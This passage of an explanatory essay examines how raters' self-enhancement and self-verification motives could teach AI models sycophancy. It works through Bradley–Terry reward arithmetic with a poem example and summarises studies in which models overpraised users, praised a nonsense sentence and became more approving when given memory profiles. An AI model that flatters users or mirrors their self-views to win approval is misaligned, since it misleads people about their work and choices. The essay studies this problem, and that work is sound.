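| Writers, if self-enhancement affects them | 80 | 40 |
| Writers, if self-verification affects them | 80 | 20 |
| Writers, if both affect them equally | 90 | 30 |

Writers who wanted only the truth should choose much as outsiders do. As in the basic two-by-two design, equally strong opposing motives would cancel out among writers who thought their essay was bad, so the experiment would need plenty of writers with each opinion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group. They could also ask some outsiders to imagine they had written the essay, to test whether paid raters who play a user choose as real users do.

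Quarrels would be harder to study this way. Someone who was there may prefer a response because it fits facts they left out of their account, and may have told the story in a way that makes outsiders sympathetic too. Researchers could reduce the first problem by asking people for all the relevant facts beforehand and giving them to both the outsiders and the AI system, but they would still have only one side of the story.

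## Which kind of flattery does each motive predict raters will reward?

Psychologists developed these theories before anyone trained an AI assistant on human ratings, so the predictions for AI training are inferred from the theories rather than observed. The predictions apply when people rate responses about their own work or conduct. Each assumes that a single motive drives every rating, which is probably never quite true.

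### Comments on a poem

Suppose a woman asks an AI system for comments on this poem, and adds that her endings always fall flat.

> The kettle ticks. My father's coat
> still keeps the shape of him.
> I hang my own beside it now,
> and I remember him.

| Motive | Response it should reward | Response that may score just as well |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | "This is beautiful. You have a real gift." | The same praise for a much worse poem |
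| Self-verification | "You're right, the ending falls flat." | The same agreement when the ending is good |
| Self-assessment | "Few amateurs would find an image as good as the coat, but anyone could have written the last line." | "I'll be blunt: this won't be for everyone." |
| Self-improvement | "Cut the last line and end on the two coats." | "Dig deeper and find your own voice." |

Self-enhancement predicts that all poets will reward praise, however good or bad the poem. Du, Xie and colleagues explain the appeal of flattery this way in *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), and cite evidence that people respond warmly to a computer's flattery even when they recognise it as insincere. The case for this prediction would be weaker if poets chose praise no more often than outsiders with the same opinion of the poem.

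Self-verification predicts that the poet will reward feedback that agrees with her description of herself. She should therefore reward criticism of her ending, whereas a confident poet should reward praise, so harsh comments can be sycophantic too. Her ending is weak and the criticism is fair, but a self-verifier would reward it even if the ending were good. The prediction fails if outsiders who share the poets' opinions of their poems like criticism at least as much as self-critical poets do, and praise at least as much as confident poets do.

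Raters motivated by self-assessment reward informative verdicts. But the poet cannot easily check how her poem compares with other people's, so she may judge a response by signs of honesty, such as a blunt tone. An assistant could then learn to sound candid without revealing much, for example by saying that her poem is not for everyone, which is true of any poem. If she still preferred a favourable verdict after learning that the assistant gives it to every poem, she would not be acting on self-assessment.

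The self-improvement motive predicts that a poet will reward advice she can use. She can test a suggestion to cut the last line by rereading the poem without it, whereas "find your own voice" may feel inspiring but gives her nothing to do. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people intended more strongly to act on advice from the sycophantic AI than from the neutral or challenging one. That does not show the advice was better, because people find it easy to act on advice that endorses what they already wanted to do. The prediction would be wrong if poets who could still revise their work valued advice no more than poets whose work was already in print.

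### What happens when developers pool the ratings

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It uses the same formula as Sharma and colleagues' analysis of raters' choices, except that s is the score of response A minus that of response B.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. If raters choose A in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)).

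Suppose 100 poets each compare praise and criticism of their own work, and each prefers whichever confirms their self-view. If 70 have positive self-views, the share Kwang and Swann estimate, praise wins 70 comparisons to 30. A reward model trained on these comparisons without information about the poets' self-views will learn to score praise about 0.85 higher (ln(0.7/0.3)) for every poet, even though none of them wanted flattery for its own sake.

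Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for this kind of missing information, which affects people's judgments but is not given to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, which seriously harms the few who need it. Similarly, the 30 self-critical poets would get the praise that the other 70 wanted.

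The last stage of training can make an assistant nearly always give the kind of response that a majority prefers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version in which training multiplies the odds of a response by e^(β × score), where β is how hard developers push for high scores. If the assistant originally praised half of the poems, a score lead of 0.85 for praise would make it praise 70% of them when β is 1, and 93% when β is 3.

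Some developers exaggerate majorities even earlier, by recording only the majority's choice for each pair of responses, which turns a 70% preference into a unanimous one. This cannot happen when people rate their own conversations, because each pair then has only one rater.

### Mild or glowing praise

Self-enhancement and pooled self-verification both predict that raters will reward praise for everyone, but they may differ in how strong the praise should be. Suppose 30 of the 100 poets think they write very well, 40 fairly well and 30 badly. All of them want their opinion of their own writing confirmed, and they can receive glowing praise, mild praise or criticism. Those who think they write fairly well like mild praise best, but would rather have glowing praise than criticism.

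| Response | Beats glowing praise | Beats mild praise | Beats criticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing praise | – | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Mild praise | 70% | – | 70% | 70% |
| Criticism | 30% | 30% | – | 30% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by the average in the last column, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Mild praise wins here because few people strongly object to it, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour such compromises.

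Self-enhancers should prefer glowing praise to mild praise, as long as they can enjoy it without believing all of it. If most raters chose glowing praise even though most thought their writing only fairly good, self-verification could not explain the result. If most chose mild praise, the result would be less decisive, because self-enhancers may also choose it if they find glowing praise too implausible to enjoy.

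### Would rating scales reward different flattery?

In laboratory studies, self-enhancement seemed stronger when people rated how much they wanted each kind of feedback, and self-verification seemed stronger when they had to choose one kind. If this carried over to AI training, raters would reward praise when using rating scales and agreement with their self-view when comparing responses side by side.

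There is good reason to doubt that it would, because people in those experiments mostly chose before reading the feedback, whereas raters judge responses afterwards. A poet deciding what to read may pick the critic because she expects to learn more. Once she has read both responses, she has already learned what they contain and been hurt by the criticism, which should shift her choice towards praise. But she has also had time to compare each response with her own opinion of the poem, which should strengthen self-verification.

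In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants talked to all three AIs before choosing one, and a small majority chose the sycophantic one, so people who can compare AIs do not reliably favour criticism.

The question that developers ask may matter more than whether they use a scale or a comparison. If how people feel about feedback depends on how favourable it is, and whether they believe it depends on how well it fits their view of themselves, then poets should choose praise more often when asked which response they liked than when asked which was more accurate. This prediction would be wrong if self-critical poets chose praise equally often under both questions.

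Scales and comparisons also differ statistically. A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much, while a model trained to predict ratings learns their average. Suppose 70 confident poets rate praise 7 out of 10 and criticism 6, while 30 self-critical poets rate praise 3 and criticism 8. Praise wins 70% of the comparisons, but criticism has the higher average rating, 6.6 against 5.8.

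Real ratings would probably not reverse the result this way. In the 1987 one-way mirror experiment, students with positive self-views favoured the matching evaluation much more strongly in their accuracy ratings than students with negative self-views did. If poets are similar, the confident majority also has the stronger preference, so averaging the ratings would also favour praise.

### Praise and agreement as separate behaviours

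Rewarding praise and rewarding agreement could produce different assistants only if a model can learn one behaviour without the other. Experiments on models' internal activity suggest that it can. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded this activity when models agreed with false claims, agreed with true ones or praised the user. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activity without it from the average activity with it. They then added the difference to the model's activity as it ran, to see whether the behaviour became more common.

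In Qwen3-30B, this changed the rate of agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the model's layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by only 1.0 point. For praise, the figures were 9.3 and 0.4 points. The separation was less clean in a small Llama model, where changing praise by 38.8 points shifted another behaviour by 7.9 points.

The researchers tested praise by inserting lines such as "You are brilliant" into answers about arithmetic and simple facts, and they did not test naturally occurring flattery. The results also do not show that different motives in raters produced the two behaviours.

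Still, if the two kinds of flattery are separate, developers may reduce one and leave the other. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. This would discourage an assistant from agreeing with a good poet that her poem is bad. It would not penalize an assistant for telling a self-critical poet that her weak poem is a masterpiece, because that response disagrees with her.

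### Do assistants praise everyone?

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared the amount of praise four models gave with the amount that was reasonable. The reasonable amount depended on the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability, so a professor deserved less praise than a child for adding two numbers. The researchers estimated it from their own judgments of 1,000 responses. By this standard, praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

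The excess praise was concentrated where the user could not easily check the verdict. GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of answers to moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 41.9% of those answers but only 0.3% of answers about chemistry. A verdict on a poem is also harder to check than a verdict on a chemistry answer. One test sentence, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", was designed to sound profound while meaning little, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited it with "a poetic, contemplative quality".

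On these more subjective tasks, users with high and low expected ability received praise at similar rates. The amount of praise also depended only weakly on how much a user deserved. GPT-5.4 gave only about four times as much praise in the most deserving tenth of cases as in the least deserving, although the deserved amount was nearly 200 times as large.

This is roughly what a reward model that had learned to praise everyone would produce. However, these tests stated or implied users' abilities without stating users' opinions of themselves. The results therefore cannot distinguish raters who wanted praise from raters who wanted confirmation and mostly thought well of themselves. Assistants may also have learned to praise users from polite human writing or from developers' instructions.

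Adding "What do you think?" to a user's message made excessive praise more common in all four models, raising it from 7.1% to 15.2% of responses in GPT-5.4. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the question may lead models to treat the user as seeking reassurance. A poet who asks it because she wants an honest opinion may therefore be less likely to get one.

### When the assistant knows what users think of themselves

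If the poet's self-view appears in her prompt, a reward model can learn to match it. Suppose that confident raters choose praise 90% of the time and self-critical raters choose criticism 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model given their self-views will learn a reward lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for praise among the confident and for criticism among the self-critical. (Perfect consistency would make the lead infinite.) A model without the self-views can learn only from the overall result, in which praise wins 66% of comparisons, a lead of about 0.66. The reward lead for matching self-views is therefore more than three times the lead for praising everyone.

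Shapira and colleagues make the same point about opinions. If raters prefer responses that endorse whatever the user believes, a reward model can learn to reward agreement with users on both sides of a debate, even if the raters' bias favours neither side.

They also conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic if the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses, because raters favour responses that match their own beliefs. Having the same person write and rate should matter even more for self-views, since a stranger's self-view is not at stake. If reward models trained on strangers' ratings mirrored self-descriptions just as strongly, self-verification would not explain the mirroring.

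Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that users seldom describe how they see themselves, so most prompts would give a reward model little to mirror. An assistant with stored memory has more to work with. If a user called herself a hopeless writer in March, the assistant may still have that description when she asks about a poem in June. But the reward model can learn to use such memories only if it receives them during training.

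Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how memory of a user affects a model's responses. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, and the researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not suggest that the narrator had done anything wrong in 30% of its responses. Adding the profiles raised this rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

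Not all of this was mirroring, because unrelated conversations containing nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the response, which may have encouraged approval.

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, students also reported how accurately the model had inferred their personality and politics from the conversations. Models that inferred a student's personality more accurately were not significantly more approving, but explanations of political topics came closer to a student's views when the model had inferred those views more accurately.

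The political result looks like mirroring, but of opinions about policy rather than self-views. The personality result is not evidence against mirroring self-views, because a model with a perfectly accurate picture of a self-critical student could mirror her by approving less. Jain and colleagues did not separate students who thought well of themselves from those who did not, and they counted only approval as sycophancy, so they would have missed a model agreeing with a student's harsh view of herself.

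A direct test would be to give an assistant the same poem with three different memories: that the poet thinks she writes well, that she thinks she writes badly, or nothing about her opinion of her writing. If the assistant has learned to praise everyone, its comments should be equally favourable each time. If it has learned to mirror, it should be harshest when the poet thinks she writes badly. If it instead praises her most in that case, that would count against mirroring and would suggest that training had rewarded reassurance for people who think badly of themselves.
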